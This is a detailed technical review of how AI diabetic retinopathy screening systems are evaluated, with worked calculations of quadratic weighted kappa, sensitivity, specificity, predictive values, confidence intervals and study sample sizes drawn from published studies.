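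Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) excluded people with no gradable eye from their accuracy figures in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*. They tested a smartphone-based camera with built-in software, without dilating drops, at a general outpatient department in Monrovia, Liberia. The software found 10 of the 11 people with referable retinopathy and correctly cleared 1,183 of the 1,187 without it, a specificity of 99.7%. Another 159 people had no gradable eye. An eye clinic later found referable disease in one person whose photographs had been ungradable.

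If the 159 count as flagged and only that one person among them had referable disease, sensitivity barely changes, to 11 of 12, but specificity drops to 88%. The true number of cases could be higher, because fewer than a third of the people sent to the eye clinic for any reason attended. Among the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes, 28 had no gradable eye. A diabetes clinic that adopted this camera could therefore expect to get no result for about a third of its patients, and neither sensitivity nor specificity measures that.

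These rules help only if the system detects bad photographs. In Krogh and colleagues' study, staff at ten Danish general practices photographed 183 people, and the software accepted every image. Two human checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. Sensitivity for any retinopathy was 73.7% with all images and 80.0% without the ungradable ones, but the second figure is based on 15 diseased images, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, found the same weakness at a health centre in Punjab, where the software accepted 46 of the 50 eyes that human graders could not read.

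A missing report has much the same effect as a missing grade. Vassallo and colleagues found that DAIRET flagged all 25 people with referable retinopathy. Another 33 people had no complete ophthalmologist's report, and the system had cleared 15 of them. If one of those 15 had referable retinopathy, sensitivity would fall from 100% to 96.2%, and if all 15 did, it would fall to 62.5%.

QWK cannot score an ungradable result, which has no defined distance from any grade, so the evaluator has to drop the image or invent a grade for it. Uddin and colleagues' method returned an ungradable result for 81 of the 3,759 gradable test images in DDR, a public dataset, and they assigned these images grade 4. Their QWK was 0.878, ahead of two rival methods at 0.862 and 0.855. Under the least favourable assignment of grades it was 0.851, behind both. Because the grades assigned to about 2% of the images could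 change the ranking, a report should give the number of ungradable results and how they were handled alongside the QWK.

### Images, eyes or people

A screening visit usually produces two to four photographs of a person's two eyes and leads to one decision about referral. The natural unit for that decision is the person, whose grade is that of the worse eye. Many studies count eyes or images instead, which gives a larger sample and different rates.

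Counting people instead of eyes can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, even when the software is the same. For example, suppose software flags 85% of diseased eyes and clears 95% of healthy ones, and its errors in a person's two eyes are independent. If it refers anyone with at least one flagged eye, a person with disease in both eyes has a 98% chance of referral, and a person with disease in one eye has an 86% chance. A person with two healthy eyes has only a 90% chance of being cleared.

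Real errors tend to occur in both eyes together, so the shift is usually smaller. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues counted visits instead of images, the local graders' sensitivity for referable retinopathy rose by about 3 points and their specificity fell by about 1, while the algorithm's figures changed by no more than about a point. For macular oedema, the graders' sensitivity rose by about 6 points.

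QWK also changes, in a direction that is hard to predict. Suppose the right eye is grade 2 and the left is grade 0, and the system swaps the two grades. QWK calculated by eye counts two serious errors. If each person is instead graded by their worse eye, the reference and the system both give grade 2 and agree perfectly. The referral is correct, but an ophthalmologist who trusted the report would look for disease in the wrong eye.

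The reference grade and the system's output must also describe the same thing. Most of Krause and colleagues' training images came from clinics where graders looked at three photographs of an eye and gave it one grade. The researchers then attached that grade to each photograph. This is tolerable for training, but in a test it would penalise a system for missing a lesion outside the frame. The test set needs a rule for people with only one readable eye. Sam and colleagues judged such people by that eye alone, so anyone with disease only in the unreadable eye counted as healthy. Scheetz and colleagues kept them only if the readable eye had referable disease.

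Counting both eyes also makes results look more precise than they are, because the second eye adds less information than another person would. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a different disease, retinopathy in premature infants. Of 100 infants, 20 had disease serious enough for referral in both eyes and 9 in one eye, and image readers detected it in 83.7% of these 49 eyes. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points either way if the eyes were independent, and about 14 points if the readers were always either right about both of an infant's eyes or wrong about both.

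Ying and colleagues recommend methods that account for the correlation between a person's two eyes. The simplest to explain is the cluster bootstrap, which draws people at random from the test set with replacement, keeps each person's eyes together, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The same procedure works for QWK.

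### Macular disease needs its own reference grade

The five retinopathy grades leave out the macula, so a system can have an excellent QWK on them and still miss macular oedema. Duggal and colleagues found that the system at the Punjab health centre detected 78.9% of eyes with referable retinopathy but only 9 of the 34 eyes with macular oedema (26.5%).

Macular disease makes up a large share of screening referrals. At one Singapore centre, suspected maculopathy accounted for 34.9% of referable eye disease, according to *Predicting the need for diabetic macular oedema treatment from photographic screening* (2025). Of the people referred for it, 8.0% received treatment for macular oedema within 540 days, compared with 0.2% of the others.

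The retinopathy grade is a poor guide to who has maculopathy. *Cost-effectiveness of digital surveillance clinics with optical coherence tomography* followed 696 people in Gloucester, England, whose photographs had shown maculopathy for the first time. Of these, 692 had nothing worse than background retinopathy in either eye, so on the R grade alone they would have gone back to routine screening. The study concentrated on people with this combination, so it doesn't measure how common the combination is among everyone with maculopathy.

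Evaluators therefore need a separate reference grade for the macula, and they have to fix its definition early. In Krause and colleagues' study, some specialists at first counted any hard exudate within two disc diameters (optic disc widths) of the fovea as referable, while others counted only those within one, so the researchers had to discard the specialists' independent macular grades. They also tuned the algorithm with the wider definition and tested it with the narrower one, which may account for some of its 97 false alarms for macular disease.

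Even with a fixed definition, a reference based on flat photographs cannot reveal swelling that neither the graders nor the software can see. If OCT is not available for everyone, a study can at least report macular disease separately and state that its reference came from photographs. Vassallo and colleagues did not grade the macula and wrote that their results do not cover referable macular disease, so a buyer cannot assume that the system's 100% sensitivity applies to everyone who needs a specialist.

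### Consecutive patients and enriched sets

A test set of consecutive patients has the same mix of disease as the clinic it came from, so it contains very little severe disease. None of the 1,051 people in Lodi had grade 3 or 4, partly because anyone with known retinopathy was already under specialist care. The 100% sensitivity was therefore measured only on moderate disease, and its lower confidence limit was 86.3%. In Liberia, Sam and colleagues had planned for 139 people with disease and found 11. They calculated that they would have needed about 15,000 participants to reach the precision they wanted.

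Adding known cases, or enriching the set, solves the shortage but changes the scores. The predictive values move, and so do sensitivity and specificity if the mix of grades changes on either side of the referral line. The invented confusion matrix from the first section gives these rates for each grade:

| Reference grade | Correct side of the referral line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 675 of 700 (96.4%) |
| 1 | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
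| 2 | 61 of 70 (87.1%) |
| 3 | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| 4 | 12 of 12 (100%) |

In the original group, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In a test set with equal numbers of each grade, the same system would have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 82%. If the evaluator left out mild disease and compared referable cases only with healthy eyes, specificity would be 96%. The system is least accurate at grades 1 and 2, on either side of the referral threshold, so any test set with few people at those grades makes it look better.

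An evaluator can correct for this by publishing the rate for each grade. A health service can then multiply each rate by that grade's share of its own referable or non-referable patients and add up the results. QWK also depends on the mix of grades, but it has no such simple correction. Uddin and colleagues' system scored 0.785 on one public dataset and 0.925 on another. Differences in grades, cameras and reference standards could all have contributed.

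Selection by image quality can go unnoticed. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) used 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. The researchers had removed poor-quality images while building the set. Results from such a set apply to photographs that pass a quality check, and a clinic has to find out how many of its own would pass.

### What STARD-AI asks authors to disclose

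Readers can allow for these choices only if the authors report them. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, extends the STARD checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies to AI systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), a guide for dental radiologists, the additions cover where the data came from, how the images were annotated and processed, how the algorithm was built, testing on outside data, fairness between groups of patients, and transparency.

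Vassallo and colleagues followed the guideline and reported the software version, a threshold that users cannot change, the use of a single grader and the lack of an "ungradable" category. They trace all 1,085 examinations from the clinic to the final analysis, including the 34 they excluded. They also list what the manufacturer would not reveal: the details of the network, the make-up of its training data, and the rule that combines four photographs into one answer for each person.

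A study can follow STARD-AI and still be weak. The Lodi and Liberian studies both followed it, but the Lodi study had one grader and no severe disease, and the Liberian study had 11 cases. The undisclosed rule for combining photographs matters because a clinic that takes two pictures per person instead of four could get different sensitivity and specificity from the same software. A buyer can require disclosure of that rule before buying, or repeat the test with the number of photographs the clinic will take.

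## Calculating quadratic weighted kappa and reading the result

The simplest score for a grading system, how often it gives the reference grade, is misleading on retinal photographs because most show no disease. Li, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Case Study*, tested a neural network on 53,574 photographs, and it gave the right grade for 75.2% of them. A program that labelled every photograph healthy would have been right for 73.8%. The network's QWK is 0.51, while that program's is 0.

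### Correcting for chance and weighting the errors

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure agreement beyond chance. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016), written for the English programme, works through an example in which two graders decide whether to refer 100 patients. One refers 40, the other refers 20, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had chosen those numbers of patients at random, they would have agreed on about 56. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (80 − 56) / (100 − 56), or about 0.55. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative value.

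This first version of kappa treats all disagreements alike, so grading a proliferative eye as healthy costs no more than grading it as severe. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let researchers give each kind of disagreement its own weight. QWK uses the square of the distance between the grades:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

- *i* is the reference grade, *j* is the system's grade, and *K* is the number of grades.
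- *Oᵢⱼ* is the observed share of images in that cell of the confusion matrix.
- *Eᵢⱼ* is the share that chance would put there: the share of images with reference grade *i*, multiplied by the share to which the system gave grade *j*.
- *wᵢⱼ* is the penalty for the error, which is zero on the diagonal.

With five grades, (K − 1)² is 16, so an error of one grade has a weight of 1/16, two grades 4/16, three grades 9/16 and four grades 1. *A reliable diabetic retinopathy grading via transfer learning and ensemble learning* (Chilukoti, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-grade error as double a one-grade error, but squaring makes its weight four times as large. Kappa is also undefined when chance disagreement is zero, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. This happens if a test set contains only healthy eyes and the system calls them all healthy.

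In 1973, Joseph Fleiss and Cohen justified the squared weights by showing that QWK can be read as an intraclass correlation. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the people measured rather than from disagreement between the measurers. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) summarises their result. Warrens (2014) later noted that the match between QWK and the intraclass correlation is approximate and holds for large samples.

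This link explains why QWK treats the grades as the evenly spaced numbers 0 to 4, although grade 2 covers a much wider range of disease than grade 1. It also explains why QWK depends on how much the people in the test set differ from one another, so the same system can score differently on a different mix of patients.

### The contests that made QWK a habit

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, ran one on retinopathy grading from February to July 2015 and scored it by QWK. The California Healthcare Foundation paid for it, and EyePACS, a screening network, supplied the photographs. Contestants received 35,126 graded photographs for training and had to grade another 53,576, according to *Diabetic retinopathy detection contest. What we did wrong* (YerevaNN, 2015), written by a team that finished 82nd of 661. Graham won with a QWK of 0.850 and described the method in *Kaggle Diabetic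 Retinopathy Detection competition report* (2015).

The photographs remained available after the contest, and researchers who used them kept using its metric. *Deep Learning based Early Detection and Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) calls QWK the "suggested evaluation metric for DR" and cites the contest. *Identifying the key components in ResNet-50 for diabetic retinopathy grading* (2021), by Huang, Lin and colleagues, introduces QWK as the contest's official metric.

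In 2019 the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society (APTOS) held a second contest on Kaggle. Albumentations' *APTOS 2019 Blindness Detection* reports 2,928 teams, and Human Unsupervised's *Diabetic Retinopathy* gives the winning QWK as 0.936. Researchers still report QWK on the APTOS photographs. *DR-LiteNet* (November 2026) uses it as the primary metric.

Developers also use QWK to guide training. *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2026) describes using QWK on a validation set to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. Huang and colleagues raised QWK by training a standard network to minimise squared error, which the top half of the formula measures. They reached a QWK of 0.863 on 42,670 of the 2015 test photographs. They also found that showing the network rare grades more often during training lowered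 QWK.

### Working out the score from a published table

Li and colleagues used the 2015 test photographs and published the full confusion matrix. Their network performs far worse than current systems, but anyone can check the arithmetic from the matrix.

| Reference grade | System: 0 | System: 1 | System: 2 | System: 3 | System: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,010 | 0 | 810 | 235 | 477 | 39,532 |
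| 1 | 3,581 | 0 | 129 | 31 | 21 | 3,762 |
| 2 | 5,552 | 0 | 1,164 | 694 | 450 | 7,860 |
| 3 | 306 | 0 | 267 | 441 | 200 | 1,214 |
| 4 | 230 | 0 | 132 | 196 | 648 | 1,206 |
| Total | 47,679 | 0 | 2,502 | 1,597 | 1,796 | 53,574 |

The division by 16 appears in both the numerator and denominator of quadratic weighted kappa and cancels, so the penalties can stay as 1, 4, 9 and 16.

1. Multiply each count by its squared distance from the diagonal and add the results. The 5,552 moderate images that the network called healthy are two grades out, so they contribute 5,552 × 4 = 22,208. All the cells together come to 49,337, or 0.92 per image.
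2. Work out what chance would put in each cell by multiplying its row total by its column total and dividing by 53,574. For moderate images called healthy, that is 7,860 × 47,679 / 53,574, or about 6,995. Apply the same penalties and add. The total is about 100,826, or 1.88 per image.
3. Divide the first total by the second and subtract from 1. The ratio is 0.489, so QWK is 0.511, which agrees with the published value.

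Counting gr 2 and above as referable in the same table gives the network's sensitivity and specificity for referral. The network flagged 4,192 of the 10,280 images with referable disease, a sensitivity of 40.8%, so it missed almost six in ten. It correctly left 41,591 of the other 43,294 images unflagged, a specificity of 96.1%.

The table also suggests that the paper's summary of results probably swaps sensitivity and specificity. Li and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of images with any retinopathy that the network graded 1 or higher. By that definition, the table gives a sensitivity of 31.1% (4,373 of 14,042 images) and a specificity of 96.2%, but the summary reports these two figures the other way round. It also reverses the figures that the paper's own text gives for an earlier network. A reader who relied on the summary would think the network detected 96% of images with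 retinopathy, when it missed more than two thirds of them.

### The same errors on a different mix of grades

The matrix can also show how much QWK depends on the mix of grades in the test set. Each row gives the network's error rates for one grade. If those rates stay fixed but the number of images with each grade changes, QWK changes too. The table below shows QWK for four mixes with the same error rates. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* gives the grade counts for APTOS 2019 and for Messidor-2, another public dataset.

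| Mix of grades | Referable images | Squared error per image | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor-2 | 26.2% | 1.17 | 2.26 | 0.48 |
| 2015 contest test set | 19.2% | 0.92 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| APTOS 2019 | 40.6% | 1.56 | 3.57 | 0.56 |
| Equal numbers of each grade | 60.0% | 2.17 | 5.20 | 0.58 |

With equal numbers of each grade, the average squared error is more than twice what it was on the contest images, yet QWK is higher. Chance disagreement has grown even faster, because a random guess is further out when the true grades are more spread out. (Sensitivity for referable disease also rises, from 41% to 62%.)

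A dataset with more disease can have a lower QWK. Messidor-2 has a larger share of referable images than the contest set, but the network scores lower on it. The extra disease in Messidor-2 is mainly mild and moderate, the grades this network classifies poorly.

The calculation above shows that QWK can change with the mix of grades, although Chilukoti and colleagues call it "robust to unbalanced data". *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* argues more generally that a change in the mix can alter both the numerator and the denominator. Published scores vary at least as widely as those in the table. *DR|GRADUATE* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2019) reports values from 0.71 to 0.84 for one system tested on five datasets. The mix of grades probably explains only part of that range.

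Merging grades changes the score too. If Li and colleagues had combined grades 0 and 1, as the Thai screening study did, the network's QWK would have been 0.56 instead of 0.51.

### Errors that cost the same but matter differently

QWK does not account for where the referral line lies. If the network had graded those 5,552 moderate images as mild instead of healthy, QWK would have risen from 0.51 to 0.68. Sensitivity and specificity for referral would have stayed at 40.8% and 96.1%, because neither grade leads to referral. Some of these patients might be re-examined a few months sooner, which is a real benefit, but a clinic using the higher-scoring version would not detect any more referable disease.

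The direction of an error does not affect QWK either, because squaring removes the sign. Chilukoti and colleagues write that QWK captures direction, but it stays at 0.51 if the rows and columns of the matrix are swapped, so that the network's grades become the truth and the human grades become the system's output. The swap raises sensitivity for referral from 40.8% to 71.1% and lowers specificity from 96.1% to 87.2%. The original network grades too low and the swapped version grades too high, and a health service might accept one and reject the other.

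Errors on a rare grade have little effect on QWK unless they are large. Li and colleagues' network never gave grade 1, so it misgraded all 3,762 mild cases. Grading them all correctly would have raised QWK only to 0.55. If the network had instead graded all 1,206 proliferative images as severe, QWK would have risen to 0.53, even though the network would never have recognised the most urgent grade. Part of that rise is deserved, since the 230 people with proliferative disease whom it had graded as healthy would now see a specialist. But the 648 it had graded correctly would no longer be marked as urgent.

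A system can get a reasonable QWK on five grades without having learned to tell all five apart. YerevaNN got their best result, about 0.50, by training a network only to separate grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4, then dividing its single output into five ranges. They also tried to train a network to tell grade 0 from grade 1, but it did not work at all.

Warrens proved that QWK can be unaffected by how many cases both graders put in the middle grade. This holds when the scale has an odd number of grades and one grader uses the lowest grade as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on. Warrens gives two invented five-grade tables that differ only in that count. The graders agree exactly on 40% of cases in one and 55% in the other, but QWK is 0.775 in both.

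A test set with equal numbers of each grade meets the condition exactly, though no screening clinic has as many proliferative eyes as healthy ones. The middle grade is moderate disease, where referral starts. If an evaluator added 1,000 correctly graded moderate images to such a set, QWK would not change, but sensitivity for referable disease would go up.

### Choosing grade cut-points to raise the score

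Many systems produce a continuous severity score, and the developer then chooses four cut-points that divide it into five grades. *Deep Learning based Early Detection and Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy* used ordinary rounding, which puts the cut-points at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Graham's winning entry in the 2015 contest used 0.57, 1.37, 2.30 and 3.12.

Graham's report explains why moving them helps. When an eye is probably healthy but could be grade 1 or 2, grade 1 can be the safer answer because it avoids QWK's four-fold penalty for a two-grade error. For example, if the chances are 60% for grade 0, 10% for grade 1 and 30% for grade 2, the expected penalty is 1.3 for answering 0, 0.9 for answering 1 and 2.5 for answering 2. Grade 1 is therefore the best answer for QWK, even though it is the least likely of the three.

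The second cut-point separates grade 1 from grade 2, so it is also the referral threshold. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.37 flags more people for referral. A developer who tunes the cut-points for QWK therefore also sets the referral threshold, without weighing missed disease against unnecessary referrals. Uddin and colleagues show a related effect with the gate in their system, a first stage that decides which images go on to detailed grading. QWK peaks at 0.825 with the gate threshold near 0.675, compared with the 0.804 they reported for referral screening. The gain comes from stopping healthy eyes that the second stage would misgrade. A stricter gate cannot find more disease, and it may stop some diseased eyes from reaching the second stage.

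Tuning the cut-points can also exaggerate performance. YerevaNN tried about 1,000 random sets of cut-points on their validation images and kept the set with the highest kappa, but acknowledged that this might fit the cut-points to those particular images. One of their earlier attempts shows how much validation and test scores can differ. They had put rotated copies of the same photographs into both the training and validation sets, and kappa was 0.55 on the validation set but 0.23 on the contest's test images. An approval study should fix the cut-points before anyone runs the system on the test set, and should name the data used to choose them.

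### Linear weights and verbal labels

The main alternative makes the penalty proportional to the distance, so a four-grade error counts four times as much as a one-grade error instead of sixteen times. Li and colleagues' network scores 0.40 with these linear weights and 0.26 without weights. Quadratic weights usually give the higher number. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* cites a comparison in which they did so for 19 of 20 published tables, and warns that researchers may choose lenient weights to make agreement look better. A report that gives a weighted kappa without naming the weights is therefore incomplete.

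Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who wants a single number, because they avoid the paradox of the central cell and are simple to interpret. Five grades can be split into two groups at four points. Each split has its own kappa, and the linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of the four. For Li and colleagues' network, the four kappas are 0.34 for any retinopathy, 0.44 for grade 2 or worse, 0.48 for grade 3 or worse and 0.42 for grade 4. Three of these splits don't decide referral, so linearly weighted kappa is still not a measure of referral. The full matrix is more useful to an evaluator than a change of weights.

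Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The network's agreement is therefore moderate. If it had graded the 5,552 images of moderate retinopathy as mild, its agreement would be substantial, but it would still miss 59% of referable disease. A reader could just as justifiably use the linear score and call the agreement only "fair".

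QWK can also be mistaken for the percentage of images graded correctly. *Deep Learning on Retina Images as Screening Tool for Diagnostic Decision Support* (2018) reports a QWK of 76.74% and calls it "a good strength of agreement", but this does not mean the system graded 77% of images correctly. Review Education Group's *AI detects retinopathy in diabetics* describes the winning 2015 system as agreeing with a doctor's opinion "85% of the time", which is probably a misreading of its QWK of 0.85.

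PHE Screening told English screening managers that there is no national benchmark for a good or inadequate kappa, and that they should never report a kappa without the table it was calculated from. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to metrics for medical data, advises reporting the percentage agreement and a confidence interval alongside kappa.

### How precise the score is

A QWK calculated from a few hundred photographs can be far from the value the system would get on a larger sample. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, in *Large sample standard errors of kappa and weighted kappa*, corrected earlier formulas that tended to make confidence intervals too wide. Their approach gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.52 for Li and colleagues' network, if the photographs are treated as independent. A test on 1,000 photographs with the same mix and error rates would give roughly 0.43 to 0.59. Most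 published differences between rival systems are smaller than the width of that interval.

The formula assumes that the error is symmetrical, which fails when QWK is close to 1. The upper confidence limit can then exceed 1, the highest possible QWK, as Revelle notes in *cohen.kappa*, the manual page for a widely used statistics program. The bootstrap avoids this problem. To compare two systems tested on the same people, the evaluator should calculate both scores in every resample and record the difference. If the middle 95% of those differences includes zero, the test has not shown that either system is better.

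Machine-learning papers often print a "±" figure that is not a confidence interval. *DR-LiteNet* reports 0.884 ± 0.010 for its own method and 0.862 ± 0.011 for a standard network, ResNet50. The "±" figures are standard deviations across five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the same dataset, so they don't measure how much the score might change at another hospital.

### Where QWK is the right choice

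QWK is still a reasonable measure of grading despite these weaknesses. It uses the whole scale, and it separates a working system from one that labels everyone healthy, which percentage agreement barely does. Among the images that Li and colleagues' network wrongly labeled healthy, QWK penalizes each of the 230 proliferative ones four times as heavily as each of the 5,552 moderate ones. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) uses QWK as its primary metric because of this heavier penalty for distant errors.

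QWK works particularly well for comparing human graders. Its symmetry is a drawback when one set of grades is the truth, but an advantage when nobody knows which grader is right. Krause and colleagues used QWK to compare graders, alongside separate measures for each severity cut-off. English screening programmes use unweighted kappa similarly, to follow trends and to find graders whose results differ from their colleagues'.

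Because of its link with intraclass correlation, QWK is also a sensible way to check whether software grades consistently enough to follow severity over time. A clinic can photograph the same eyes twice on one day and calculate QWK between the two sets of grades. QWK penalizes a two-grade difference four times as heavily as a one-grade difference, and a doctor could easily mistake a two-grade difference for rapid progression.

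## Calculating sensitivity and specificity for referral and reading the result

To calculate sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator chooses a referral threshold and then does simple division. The DAIRET study from Lodi, Italy, which Vassallo and colleagues published in October 2026, is a good example. Its software classifies each person as "suspected" or "not suspected", and the study reports how many people at each grade got each result.

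| Ophthalmologist's grade | Not suspected | Suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 705 | 161 | 866 |
| 1, mild | 75 | 85 | 160 |
| 2, moderate | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 780 | 271 | 1,051 |

### The same answers scored against two targets

If the target is any retinopathy, the software flagged 110 of the 185 people who have it. If the target is referable disease, defined here as grade 2 or worse without considering the macula, it flagged all 25 people who have it.

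| | Any retinopathy | Referable disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 110 of 185 (59.5%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Specificity | 705 of 866 (81.4%) | 780 of 1,026 (76.0%) |
| Positive predictive value | 110 of 271 (40.6%) | 25 of 271 (9.2%) |
| Negative predictive value | 705 of 780 (90.4%) | 780 of 780 (100%) |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.35 | 0.13 |

A vendor could truthfully report a sensitivity of 59.5% or 100%, depending on the target, so the figure can't be interpreted unless the target is stated. In Lodi, people with mild disease stay in yearly screening whatever the software reports, so the second column is the relevant one. A service that gives people without retinopathy a longer screening interval would also need the first column, because the software cleared 75 of the 160 people with mild disease.

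Kappa was lower for referable disease, where the software missed nobody, than for the other target, where it missed 75 people. Kappa combines misses and false alarms in one figure, and for referable disease there were 246 false alarms and 25 cases. Vassallo and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.13 partly to the rarity of referable disease and partly to the software flagging ten times as many people as had it. A buyer who shortlisted triage software by kappa could have rejected this product without learning that it missed no referable cases.

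The target also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked for disease. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested a later version of IDx-DR with a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. The software's sensitivity was 97.3% when expert readers judged those same pictures, but 79.6% when the readers used wide-field stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans, because these showed disease that the handheld pictures did not.

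### What 25 out of 25 can prove

The 95% confidence interval for 25 out of 25 runs from 86.3% to 100%. Vassallo and colleagues calculated it by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which gives the range of true sensitivities that could plausibly have produced the result. If the true sensitivity were 86.3%, the chance of flagging all 25 diseased people would be 0.863 to the power of 25, or 2.5%. A lower sensitivity would make a perfect score even less likely, so the interval starts at 86.3%. When a system misses some cases, the lower end is the sensitivity at which the chance of that many misses or fewer would be 2.5%.

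The formula in most introductory textbooks, the Wald interval, fails here. The interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* is the number of people with the disease. With no misses among 25 people, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the sensitivity is known exactly. *Sample size determination for point-of-care COVID-19 diagnostic tests* (2023) reports the general criticism that Wald intervals contain the true sensitivity much less often than they should. Exact intervals tend to be slightly too wide, which is the safer error in an approval study.

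When a study misses no cases, dividing 3.7 by the number of people with the disease gives approximately the highest miss rate consistent with the result. For 25 people this gives about 15%, close to the exact 13.7%, and the approximation improves as the number grows.

### How many people with disease a study needs

Suppose a health service wants evidence that sensitivity is above 85%, with the whole exact confidence interval above that figure. The number of diseased people the study needs depends on how many of them the system misses.

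| People missed | Fewest diseased people needed | Observed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 100% |
| 1 | 35 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 46 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 75 | 93.3% |
| 10 | 119 | 91.6% |

The Lodi result only just passes. If one person whom the software cleared and the ophthalmologist never fully graded had referable disease, the lower limit would fall to 80.4%.

Nobody knows the number of misses in advance, so a planner has to assume a true sensitivity and calculate how likely the study is to pass. If the true sensitivity is 95%, a study with 75 diseased people has an 83% chance of passing. If it is 90%, the study needs about 370 diseased people for an 80% chance, because 90% is much harder to distinguish from 85%. In Lodi, 2.4% of people had referable disease. A clinic with that prevalence would have to screen about 3,150 people if the true sensitivity were 95%, and more than 15,000 if it were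 90%. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (2023) provides tables for planners who prefer to fix the width of the exact interval, and takes prevalence into account.

The original IDx-DR trial had a sensitivity goal of 85%, but its formal statistical test was only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that 149 people with disease would give at least an 85% chance of passing that test if the true sensitivity was 85%. The trial ended up with 198 people with disease, and the system detected 87.4% of them. A trial would need more than 1,600 people with disease to have an 80% chance of showing that a system with a true sensitivity of 87.4% exceeds 85%.

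Specificity needs its own test. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* (2025) describes the usual rule for confirmatory studies, under which a product succeeds only if sensitivity and specificity each exceed a preset minimum. If each test has an 85% chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of passing both is only about 72%. Specificity is rarely the obstacle, because screening studies include enough people without disease to estimate it precisely. The Lodi study had 1,026 such people, and its confidence interval for specificity was 73.3% to 78.6%.

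### Why nine in ten flagged people had no referable disease

The positive predictive value of 9.2% means that DAIRET flagged about 11 people for every one with referable disease. Most of this follows from the low prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If specificity had been 90% instead of 76%, the positive predictive value in Lodi would still have been only about 20%. With specificity at 76% in a clinic where 20% of people had referable disease, it would have been 51%. The negative predictive value depends just as much on prevalence. A program that cleared all 1,051 people without analysing any photographs would have had a negative predictive value of 97.6%, so a value of 99% or 100% from a screening clinic is weak evidence that the software detects referable disease.

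Some of the 246 false alarms were still useful. In 85 cases, the person had mild retinopathy. Among the 161 people with no retinopathy, the ophthalmologist noted another finding that might need an eye doctor in 35, most often a membrane on the surface of the retina. Image artefacts and harmless reflections accounted for 39 more, and the report gave no explanation for 81.

The reflections occurred mainly in young people. Specificity for referable disease was 82.2% in people aged 65 or over and 70.0% in younger people. Among the 77 people with type 1 diabetes, who were mostly younger, it was 50.0%. Vassallo and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the type 1 group is small. But Abràmoff and colleagues also found higher specificity in people over 65 in the IDx-DR trial, and suggested the same cause. A clinic for young adults with type 1 diabetes should expect many more false alarms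 than the overall specificity implies.

### Misses that count the same

Sensitivity counts every missed person equally, whether their disease is moderate or about to cause a bleed. In the invented confusion matrix from the first section, the system flagged 90 of the 100 people with referable disease. The table compares it with a second invented system that also flags 90 of the same 100.

| Reference grade | First system flags | Second system flags |
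|---|---|---|
| 2, moderate | 61 of 70 (87%) | 68 of 70 (97%) |
| 3, severe | 17 of 18 (94%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| 4, proliferative | 12 of 12 (100%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| All referable | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

The second system does not refer half of the people who need to see a specialist within weeks. If the two systems also had the same specificity, no score calculated from the folded two-by-two table could distinguish them.

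Most real systems resemble the first, because advanced disease usually produces more and larger lesions. The Lodi study cannot show whether this is true of DAIRET, since nobody in it had grade 3 or 4. In the handheld trial, the software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, a sensitivity of 77%, slightly below its 79.6% for all referable disease. It is therefore risky to rely on the assumption that software which found every moderate case would also find severe ones, even though that is a reasonable guess.

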